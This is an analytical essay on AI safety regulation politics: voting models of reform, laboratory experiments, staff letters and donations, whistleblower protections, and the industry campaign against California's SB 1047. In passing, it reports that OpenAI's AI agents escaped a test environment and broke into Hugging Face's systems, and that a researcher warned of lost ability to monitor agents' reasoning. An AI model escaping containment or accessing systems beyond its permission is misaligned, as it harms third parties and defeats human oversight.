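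Success may make such promises even less reliable. Jain and Mukand (2005), in *Public Opinion and the Dynamics of Reform*, argue that a reform that is going well can shift political power and make later redistribution less likely, and that public opinion may then turn against the reform. Among developers, a company that prospered under a standard could afford more lobbyists than the companies it owed money.

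Paying in advance avoids the problem of trust, and it can be cheap. A and B need only one more vote, and C expects to lose only 1/3. A payment of 1/2 before the vote would win C over and leave A and B with 5.5 of their 6. Competitors can't easily pay each other for votes, but they could share testing tools or pay to train auditors whom everyone can use.

A legislature can also protect likely losers in the bill itself, for example with an exemption or a limit on liability, but it can later remove that protection. New York's legislature replaced much of the RAISE Act after passing it, and although that change helped developers, another might not. A delayed start, like the one Illinois set for audits, is somewhat easier to trust because a developer benefits from the delay before it has to comply.

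### How well the model fits AI developers

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, every voter counts equally. But a statement from Google or OpenAI carries more weight with a legislator than one from a start-up, and probably inside a trade association too. Unequal weight can strengthen the bias or remove it. If developer A in the table had three votes and the others had one each, the standard would pass by 4 to 3, but if C had the three votes instead, it would fail by 5 to 2.

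Developers can also spend money to influence the outcome, and this is a bigger problem for the theory. Fernandez and Rodrik say their result holds only if people have no free way to turn the strength of their preferences into political influence. If lobbying were perfectly efficient, every reform whose total gains exceed its total losses would pass. In the table, A and B together would spend up to 6 to get the standard, while C, D and E together would spend at most 1 to stop it.

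Real lobbying is less efficient. It takes money and staff, and a developer that wants a standard may hope that another will pay for the campaign. *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) discusses this as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one person bears a cost, but each would prefer it to be someone else. With only a few large developers, though, one may well gain enough from a standard to pay for a campaign alone. The model therefore seems more useful for explaining the position of an association whose members have an equal say than the outcome of a fight in which individual companies spend freely.

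The model's "total gain" counts only the voters' gains. In the trade examples, the voters are the whole society, so the total includes everybody. In the table, the voters are developers, so the 5 leaves out customers and anyone whom an AI-assisted attack might injure. A standard could save many lives and still leave every developer worse off. Developers would then oppose it both before and after it took effect, and uncertainty would not be the reason. A standard could also benefit most developers and harm the public, for instance by keeping new competitors out. At most, the model explains why developers would reject a rule that is good for developers, and it can't establish whether the public should want that rule.

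Finally, Fernandez and Rodrik assume that everyone knows how many people will gain, but developers have to guess. A developer that thinks it has a 20% chance of doing well under an audit may oppose a bill that a very similar company supports because that company puts its own chance at 60%. This could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, since they may have thought their chances were good. But assuming the right odds can explain almost any pattern of support and opposition, so this explanation needs evidence of what the developers believed at the time.

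### What happened in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by telling people their exact odds. Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, did this with 320 people at the University of Bremen. They ran four versions of a vote, each with 16 groups of five, and paid the participants according to the result.

Everyone started with 240 points, worth €9.60. In the version closest to the table of developers, two members of each group knew that a reform would give them 126 points each. Of the other three, one would gain 126 points and two would lose 69 each, and a random draw would decide who. Each of the three therefore stood to lose 4 points on average. The reform would raise the group's total by 20%. The groups voted twice, and only the second result counted for payment. If a reform passed the first time, the uncertain members learned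 whether they would gain or lose before voting again.

In a comparison version, the members knew from the start who would gain and lose. The other two versions covered the reverse case, in which only two of the five members end up gaining.

| Version | Reforms that should pass in the final vote, if members care only about their own money | Passed in the first vote | Passed in the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
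| Three of five gain, members uncertain | 0 of 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Three of five gain, members certain | 16 of 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Two of five gain, members uncertain | 0 of 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Two of five gain, members certain | 0 of 16 | 4 | 3 |

The reverse case went much as Fernandez and Rodrik would expect. Eight of the 16 groups tried the reform, and seven of those repealed it once the losers knew who they were. In the main case, their theory predicts that uncertain groups will always reject the reform, but ten passed it in the first vote, only two fewer than when everyone knew the results in advance.

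The individual votes help explain this. They add up to 46 yes votes out of 80 in the first round of each version, with and without uncertainty. Under uncertainty, the reform lost some votes from members who would have gained but no longer knew it, and won about as many from members who would otherwise have known they would lose. Only 6% of those facing a certain loss voted yes, compared with a third of those who were uncertain.

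The two sure gainers are in favor, so the reform needs only one more vote from the other three members. In a group this small, a one-in-three chance of each voting yes is enough to pass most reforms. At least one of the three will vote yes about 70% of the time, so the reform would pass in about 11 of 16 groups.

Paetzel and colleagues wanted to know why so many people voted against their own expected interest. Before the vote, they had each participant make a series of choices between splitting 100 points equally with a stranger and taking an unequal split. In some choices, the unequal split gave the stranger more and raised the total. Participants who would give up points to raise the total were also more likely to vote for a reform that they expected to lose from. Dislike of inequality worked in the opposite direction. Participants who were sure to gain but voted no tended to be those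 who had given up points to avoid being better off than the stranger. Concern for the total had the larger effect. Across all four versions, 28% of the members in the losing or uncertain role voted yes in the first round, while 10% of those sure to gain voted no. Attitudes to risk made no measurable difference.

Some of the yes votes may also have been nearly random, since an expected loss of 4 points is worth only €0.16 and gives little reason to vote either way. Paetzel and colleagues concluded that mistakes alone couldn't explain the ten passes. But their calculation assumed every voter was equally likely to make a mistake, however much it would cost, whereas people are probably more careless when less money is at stake.

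Mui and Cason (2004), in *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, found that uncertainty still made reform less common in an experiment where members had to pay to take part in the decision, a result closer to Fernandez and Rodrik's. The payment gave members a reason to stay out and let others on their side bear the cost, unless they thought their own participation might change the outcome.

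Raising the price of taking part reduced participation in both the majority and the minority. Most people would expect this, but the standard theory can't account for it. In the standard equilibrium, people choose at random whether to take part, and they do so only if both options are equally attractive. When the price rises, their chance of changing the outcome must rise too to keep them indifferent, and this can require some people to take part more often.

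Mui and Cason's results fit better with a theory called quantal response, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when mistakes are expensive. Goeree and Holt set out how it works. In one common version, the probability of taking part is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*μ*))

where *d* is how much better off a person expects to be by taking part and *μ* measures how noisy the choices are. If *d* is 1 and *μ* is 1, the person takes part 73% of the time. If *μ* is 5, the figure falls to 55%, which is nearly random. A higher price lowers *d*, and so makes participation less attractive to everybody. The same theory would lead one to expect many more "wrong" votes in Bremen from people who expected to lose 4 points than from people who were sure to lose 69, and that is what happened.

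The price of taking part is probably one reason the two experiments disagree. Voting was free in Bremen, so an uncertain member who voted yes out of generosity or carelessness lost 4 points on average. If members have to pay to act, fewer of them will do so for the sake of the group. Chance may be another reason. With 16 groups in each version, Paetzel and colleagues could have detected only a large effect. In the final vote, 8 uncertain groups passed the reform, compared with 12 informed groups. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if uncertainty had no effect. Their results rule out the strict prediction that every uncertain group will reject the reform, but a moderate bias against it remains possible.

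Researchers have since run experiments on related questions. Krügel and Traub (2018) studied reciprocity and resistance to change, Ginzburg and Guerra (2019) studied voting on whether to learn more, and Haas and colleagues (2021) studied polarizing information and support for reform.

Companies are likely to behave more selfishly than the Bremen participants. A developer deciding on an audit law has far more than €0.16 at stake, and its executives answer to investors who expect them to put the company first. It also has to spend time and money to make its position count, as Mui and Cason's participants did. In a small association, it can often see that its own vote may decide the result, and Bremen participants who thought their vote would do so were less likely to support a reform that would hurt them. Fernandez and Rodrik's assumption of pure self-interest is therefore probably more accurate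 for a developer than for its employees, who can favor a standard because it helps others without having to justify the cost to shareholders.

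## Why staff may side with or against their employer

An employee of a frontier developer may own shares in the company, want to keep her job and also fear an AI disaster. She may also know how well the company would do in an audit. Two colleagues can therefore disagree about a bill even if they agree on how it would affect the company.

### What an employee could gain or lose

Shares are the easiest part to put a number on. Suppose an employee holds $1 million in shares, and a proposed standard has a one-third chance of raising their value by 15% and a two-thirds chance of lowering it by 10%. She works out what to expect in the same way as an uncertain developer:

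(1/3 × $150,000) − (2/3 × $100,000) ≈ −$16,700

If she cared only about her shares, she would oppose the standard unless its chance of helping her company were above 40%.

An investor can own shares in several developers, so that gains at one partly offset losses at another. An employee often has most of her savings in one developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had about $2 million in OpenAI shares, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns. For someone in that position, losing a tenth of the shares' value would probably hurt more than gaining a tenth would help.

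Inside knowledge can change an employee's estimate of the odds. An engineer who knows her company's safety records are complete might put its chance of gaining at 60%, which turns the expected loss into a gain of $50,000. If she knows the records are a mess and puts the chance at 10%, she expects to lose $75,000, but she may also have the best reason to think the company needs an audit. In either case, she can't see her competitors' records, and her company's share price depends partly on how those competitors do.

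Her belief about the danger can easily matter more than her shares. If she thinks the standard would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, she should support it as long as avoiding that catastrophe is worth more than $1.67 million to her. If she thinks the cut would be only a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold rises to $16.7 million. Someone who thinks AI could kill her family might value avoiding the catastrophe even more highly. But if she thinks the standard would prevent nothing, she has no safety benefit to weigh against her shares, however much she cares about other people.

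Career interests probably divide safety staff from product staff. Mandatory audits would make people who can test models and document risks more valuable, while a release delayed by an audit could cost a product manager a bonus. In the table, both employees hold the same shares, and all the figures are invented.

| | Safety researcher | Product manager |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | −$16,700 | −$16,700 |
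| Career | +$20,000 | −$15,000 |
| Value placed on lower risk | +$30,000 | +$5,000 |
| Total | +$33,300 | −$26,700 |

These totals indicate what each employee should want, but employees may not say so in public. Suppose a signature on an open letter has a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding whether the standard passes. The researcher's $33,300 then gives her an expected gain of about $33 from signing. If signing also carries a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million in pay and shares, the expected cost is $1,000. She will sign only if she values speaking out for its own sake or thinks her name will persuade others. The same reasoning applies to a product manager who wants to speak against a standard that the company supports. Public statements by staff may therefore be better evidence of what they risk by speaking than of who gains from a bill.

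### What staff have said in public

Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether a representative sample of frontier developers' staff support a particular safety bill. The closest is an anonymous survey by AIWI and Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers concerns about AI and barriers to raising them, but not views on bills. AIWI plans to publish a report but doesn't seem to have released a sample size, response rate or results. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* mentions anonymous surveys in which employees reported fearing retaliation, but this doesn't show what they think of safety standards.

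The clearest staff statement on an actual bill came in September 2024, when about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed SB 1047 as it awaited Governor Newsom's decision (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). They argued that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI opposed the bill, so its current employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employer.

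If the four companies' AI units employed about 10,000 people at the time, the signers equaled roughly 1% of that number, and less without the former employees. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, so some signers may have supported it partly to protect themselves.

A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people could understand or control.

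The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports a later total of 1,324. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff that had signed by that evening. The estimate is based on slightly higher signer counts and on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

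| Employer | Signers in the saved copy | Share of all signers | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |

The staff who signed the letter were largely in line with management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing may have been less comfortable for staff at Meta and Google. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

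Signing the letter also does not imply support for a mandatory standard. The letter contains no audit duty, fine or deadline, and its signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause.

Some signers had strong reservations. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of the AI developer Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Dean Ball, who had argued against a central AI regulator and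 now works at OpenAI, also signed. People with such different views could all sign the letter because it left open what any rule would require and which company would lose by it.

A political donation is a stronger signal of support than a signature because it costs money. Anthropic employees gave $263,000 in 80 donations to Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and about $202,000 in 69 donations to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, according to the news site Transformer. Google employees gave the two candidates about $154,000 in 74 donations. Donors may have other reasons to like these candidates, but both are unusually closely tied to AI safety bills.

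A few employees gave most of the money. Six donations to Public First, a political committee that favors AI regulation, account for $3.15 million of the $5.29 million that Anthropic's employees gave to AI-related political groups. One software engineer gave $250,000 of the $320,000 or more that Mission Local traced to Google DeepMind's staff.

There is little direct evidence that staff oppose safety standards. Employees of frontier developers seem to have written no letter against SB 1047, SB 53 or SB 315 comparable to the 2024 letter in favor. The publicly visible opposition comes mostly from company leaders. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped fund a rival political group that had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

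### Why the visible opinions may mislead

Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees support a bill and 600 oppose it. Somebody organizes a letter in favor of it, and one supporter in ten signs. Nobody organizes a letter against it, perhaps because the company's lobbyists are already making that case. The public sees 40 names in favor and none against, although most of the staff oppose the bill.

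About 96% of the staff counted in the LinkedIn estimate had not signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the first evening. Some surely disagreed with it, while others may not have heard of it, may have thought letters useless, or may have agreed but worried about their jobs. Organizers also seem to have concentrated on prominent people, as thezvi notes, so the list probably overstates support among ordinary staff compared with senior researchers.

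Staff who donate are also a self-selected group. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* suggests that some of the giving by Anthropic and OpenAI staff may reflect the influence of effective altruism, a movement that has long prioritized AI risk.

Employees have sometimes risked a lot of money by dissenting. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting his $2 million at risk. OpenAI has since dropped the policy, The Information reports. For the employee with $1 million in shares, losing them all would cost 60 times the standard's expected effect on their value.

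Employees may also hold back when an outside reviewer questions them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that they may do so if a bad answer could delay a release or lower the company's value, since all employees benefit from timely releases and a valuable company. They may fear breaking a confidentiality agreement too. Reviewers can reduce the problem with private interviews and anonymous surveys, and companies can explain exactly what staff are free to share.

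People who disagree with a company may leave, which makes the remaining staff look more united. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Kokotajlo and three other employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. All four had left by the following May, so a survey of OpenAI's staff that summer would have missed them.

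### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* printed a statement from OpenAI's research leaders. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in public. They also said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

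Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He also said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean OpenAI was suggesting he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* adds that the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

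OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but OpenAI hasn't explained what the three did, so their former colleagues can't be sure what to avoid. Wang described the message to them as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Even if she is wrong about OpenAI's motive, cautious employees might now say less to outside auditors, and mandatory audits depend on employees who are willing to talk.

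### What the law protects

Before the state laws, an employee could report a dangerous release even though her employer had broken no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework. SB 53 and the Illinois act also protect whistleblowers, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

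The protections in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* start on January 1, 2027. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

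According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product manager who notices a problem may not qualify. The act protects reports to state and federal authorities, to the employee's superiors and to certain colleagues who can investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, and it doesn't cover signing a letter about a bill.

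Enforcement could also be weak. The act's list of violations that carry fines doesn't mention retaliation, and the act gives employees no right to sue under it. An employee might have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which still applies. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment Senator Rush offered that July, would have forbidden developers to discriminate against "any person" who made a protected disclosure.

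The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but less so for confidential reports to an attorney general.

### Whether staff have changed a company's position

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of staff pressure changing a frontier developer's position on a safety bill. SB 1047 was the best opportunity. In August 2024, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), publicly accused the company of fearmongering about the bill. OpenAI had argued for federal rules instead, but the two replied that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful ones, Digital Trends reported. The letter from about 120 employees followed in September. OpenAI did not drop its opposition, and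 Newsom vetoed the bill.

OpenAI did support SB 315 two years later, but the July 2026 letter can't be the reason. The governor signed that bill on July 6, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, three weeks before the letter appeared. OpenAI's endorsement of the letter is also poor evidence of pressure from staff, since the company helped write it and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed both managers and staff.

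Staff may influence a company in private meetings before it takes a position. A company that hires many people who worry about AI risk may support stricter rules without any of them signing a letter. This may partly explain why Anthropic has backed more safety bills than its competitors, although its leaders hold similar views and chose whom to hire.

Employees can make a company reverse a decision when nearly all of them act together, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they got Sam Altman reinstated. But they were defending their chief executive, and their own shares may have been at stake. Staff who want a safety standard that their managers oppose have never acted together on that scale.

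## How a common front of opponents forms

Companies can act together on a bill much more easily than their employees can. They already belong to trade associations that employ lobbyists, and signing an association's letter puts nobody's job at risk. In 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI, venture capital firms and start-up founders opposed California's SB 1047, although it would have affected them in very different ways.

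### Why companies with different prospects sign the same letter

Suppose two developers face a bill that would require audits. The first knows it will lose 2 if the bill passes. The second is as uncertain as developer C in the earlier voting example, and expects to lose 1/3. If a company's opposition cuts the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, opposing it is worth 0.2 to the first developer but only about 0.03 to the second. A campaign that costs 0.1 in staff time and bad publicity makes sense only for the first. But if an association has already written a letter and signing it costs 0.01, both will sign.

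A third developer that expected to gain 0.5 from the bill would gain only 0.05 by campaigning for it, so it would not spend 0.1 on a campaign. Legislators would hear from the sure loser and the uncertain company but not from the winner.

Associations could join the front against SB 1047 with little effort. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent the first joint letter in March for eight associations, and one of its lobbyists signed for all of them. The same lobbyist signed for fourteen in September, when the Chamber (2024) asked Governor Newsom for a veto. That request repeated whole paragraphs from the Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which legislators had received two weeks earlier. A year later, the Chamber and its allies reused the March letter's line about sharing the goal of safe and responsible AI in their letter against SB 53.

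In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed nineteen organizations that opposed the bill outright. They included the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents suppliers of traffic barriers. Their members had no frontier models for the bill to regulate, so uncertainty about audits poorly explains why they opposed it. They may have worried about losing AI tools that they buy, but they were probably just backing the Chamber on a matter where they had nothing to lose.

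A joint letter also needs objections that every signer can accept. A company that fears audits and one that fears lawsuits may disagree about how to fix a bill, but both can say that the federal government should handle the issue instead. The March letter made this argument, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote in August that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts. A company can also make this argument without revealing what it fears about its own models or records.

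The case for federal regulation was serious. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. Anthropic accepted that federal regulation might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, and Congress still hasn't acted.

Open-weight developers, closed developers and investors can all cite competition with China as another objection, whichever of them a bill would hurt most. The Chamber warned that SB 1047 would let countries with looser rules dominate AI. Abiri found OpenAI and Google using similar language in their advice to the federal government in 2025.

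### Why associations side with their most opposed members

The committee's June list named no frontier developer. But Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple all belonged to TechNet, one of the associations on the list. Their membership doesn't prove that they agreed with TechNet, because, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes, a company can belong to a trade group without supporting all its positions.

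Associations have a reason to give the most weight to the members who would lose the most. Suppose a bill would give eight members of an association 1 each and cost the other two 3 each, for a net gain of 2. The two losers may threaten to leave if the association supports the bill. The eight winners probably won't leave if it opposes the bill, because they also value its work on taxes and other laws. An association that wants to keep all ten members will therefore oppose the bill or stay silent.

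Research on American business associations supports this account. Political scientist Cathie Jo Martin argues in *Stuck in Neutral* (2000) that large associations compete for members and therefore avoid positions that would offend a vocal minority. In 1993, for example, the US Chamber of Commerce was open to making employers pay for health insurance, but it reversed itself early the next year after members and Republican politicians protested.

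Members on the other side can also threaten to leave, but this doesn't always work. Apple and three power companies left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over its stance on climate policy, and the Chamber did not give up its opposition. An association that depends on a few large companies for its income may follow them even if smaller members object more strongly. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group's largest members tend to carry most of the cost of acting together.

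TechNet's position on SB 1047 fits Martin's account fairly well. It opposed the bill outright, while Google registered "oppose unless amended", Meta registered only "concerns" and Anthropic offered to support an amended version. But associations don't always take the hardest line. BSA, which represents software companies, chose "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047, and TechNet and the California Chamber chose the same position on the milder SB 53. Two other associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, did oppose SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

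### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 went well beyond the disclosure laws that California and New York have since adopted. Its June 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as much computing power.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to check whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage in specified ways, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would have needed outside audits starting in 2028. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of customers who bought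 enough computing power to train a covered model.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors, issued guidance and, starting in 2027, reset the computing threshold. The committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous" because they resembled what developers already claimed to do.

Scott Wiener amended his bill several times. The March version required a developer to certify that a model was safe before training it. The Chamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee's staff agreed that a similar clause in a later version put developers in an impossible position and proposed removing it.

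The August amendments went further, abolishing the Frontier Model Division, removing the threat of perjury charges and limiting most penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".

### How each company responded

The associations opposed the bill first, and the largest developers followed. Meta wrote to Wiener in June. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee then listed positions for Google, Meta and IBM, according to Transformer. OpenAI waited until August, when Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company was joining "other AI labs, developers, experts" and members of Congress. By then, Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill.

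| Organization | Position on SB 1047 | Main objection or request |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Oppose unless amended | California would become a poor place to develop AI |
| Meta | "Concerns" | Standards that don't exist yet; burdens on open models |
| OpenAI | Oppose | The federal government should regulate frontier models |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral | A national law would be better |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favorable | Less enforcement before any harm has occurred |
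| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Support | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Oppose | Harm to start-ups |

Some companies' registered positions were milder than their public statements. Meta registered only "concerns" about SB 1047, but its lobbyist told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that it was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", so Meta was probably not asking for amendments.

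Investors campaigned hardest. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to legislators. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter from more than 130 founders. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports their warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The warning was misleading because the bill then threatened perjury charges only for lying to the state. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives would still struggle to make sworn statements about such uncertain risks.

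Anthropic's letters show most clearly how a company changed its mind. In July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written. It objected that the state could sue a developer before any harm had occurred, under guidance that nobody had drafted yet. It also feared that the Frontier Model Division might harm developers, depending on the division's "opinions or political agenda". Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product. It doubted that a new agency with no experience building frontier models would do better.

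Anthropic proposed that companies write their own protocols and share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. The August amendments met its main demands on penalties and the Frontier Model Division, but kept the identity checks for cloud customers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could manage the burden.

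Readers still disagree about how supportive this letter was. Some treat it as effectively an endorsement, since it came just before the final votes and Anthropic had won many of its changes. Others note that Anthropic never registered support and spent much of the letter on the bill's remaining problems. A governor might reasonably veto a bill that is only probably better than nothing and wait for a better one. The letter helped the bill's supporters, but it gave Newsom no reason to think Anthropic would object to a veto. He vetoed the bill on September 29 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

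### Which opponents were uncertain

Google, Meta and OpenAI could be fairly sure the bill would cover them. By Andreessen Horowitz's count, Google and Meta had each trained a model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and OpenAI probably had too. The firm cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a developer at 3 × 10²⁵ would pass 10²⁶ in about ten months.

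Meta also had good reason to expect to lose more than its competitors. It published its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and the June version of the bill kept the original developer responsible for a modified model unless someone else retrained it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. But the committee's staff noted that about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) can be enough to start changing a model's behavior. They also cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore make Meta's model more dangerous at almost no cost, and Meta would remain responsible for it. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under this rule.

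Meta couldn't know whether anyone would cause a catastrophe with Llama or how a court would judge its precautions. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint about a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist". But Meta could be surer that it would lose than how much it would lose, so it looks more like a developer that knows it will lose than like those in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, which don't know whether they will gain or lose.

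OpenAI is harder to classify. In its letter, the company didn't estimate any costs or identify a duty it couldn't meet. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision. This was slightly unfair, since the company did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols on weapons risks. OpenAI could probably have estimated the routine costs, because it already had a safety framework broadly similar to what the bill required. Its letter is consistent with a sincere preference for federal rules, fear of lawsuits, or a wish to avoid binding rules altogether.

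Start-ups had more reason to be uncertain about whether the bill would cover them. Andreessen Horowitz argued that its "arbitrary and shifting" thresholds would eventually apply to many of them. The Frontier Model Division could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, and nobody knew what it would choose. But only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost requirement.

Some of Andreessen Horowitz's claims about coverage were also doubtful. The firm wrote that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the committee defined a "developer" as someone who trained or retrained a model with a large amount of computing power. The firm also counted three existing models as above the bill's retraining threshold, although that threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered.

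By late August, the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on retraining one, as Wiener told Ghaffary (2024), so most small start-ups could be confident they were exempt. If their investors had mainly feared that the bill would cover these start-ups directly, the investors should have softened their stance, but Ghaffary still described Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as critics with lobbyists working on the bill.

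Start-ups may have worried more about the bill's indirect effects. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many build on free models because they can't afford to train their own. If liability led Meta to stop publishing Llama, they would lose it even though the law didn't cover them, and they couldn't know whether Meta would do this. But Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, so these investors may not have opposed the bill only on behalf of small companies.

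The associations' response to the amendments is the best evidence that uncertainty wasn't their main reason for opposing the bill. In March, the Chamber complained that nobody could tell what the bill meant by models with "similar" performance to very large ones. By June that test was gone, and only computing power and cost remained. In August, the Chamber complained that the bill relied on those two measures instead of a model's capabilities. It had always disliked thresholds based on size, but removing the vague test did nothing to reduce its opposition, and it now wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

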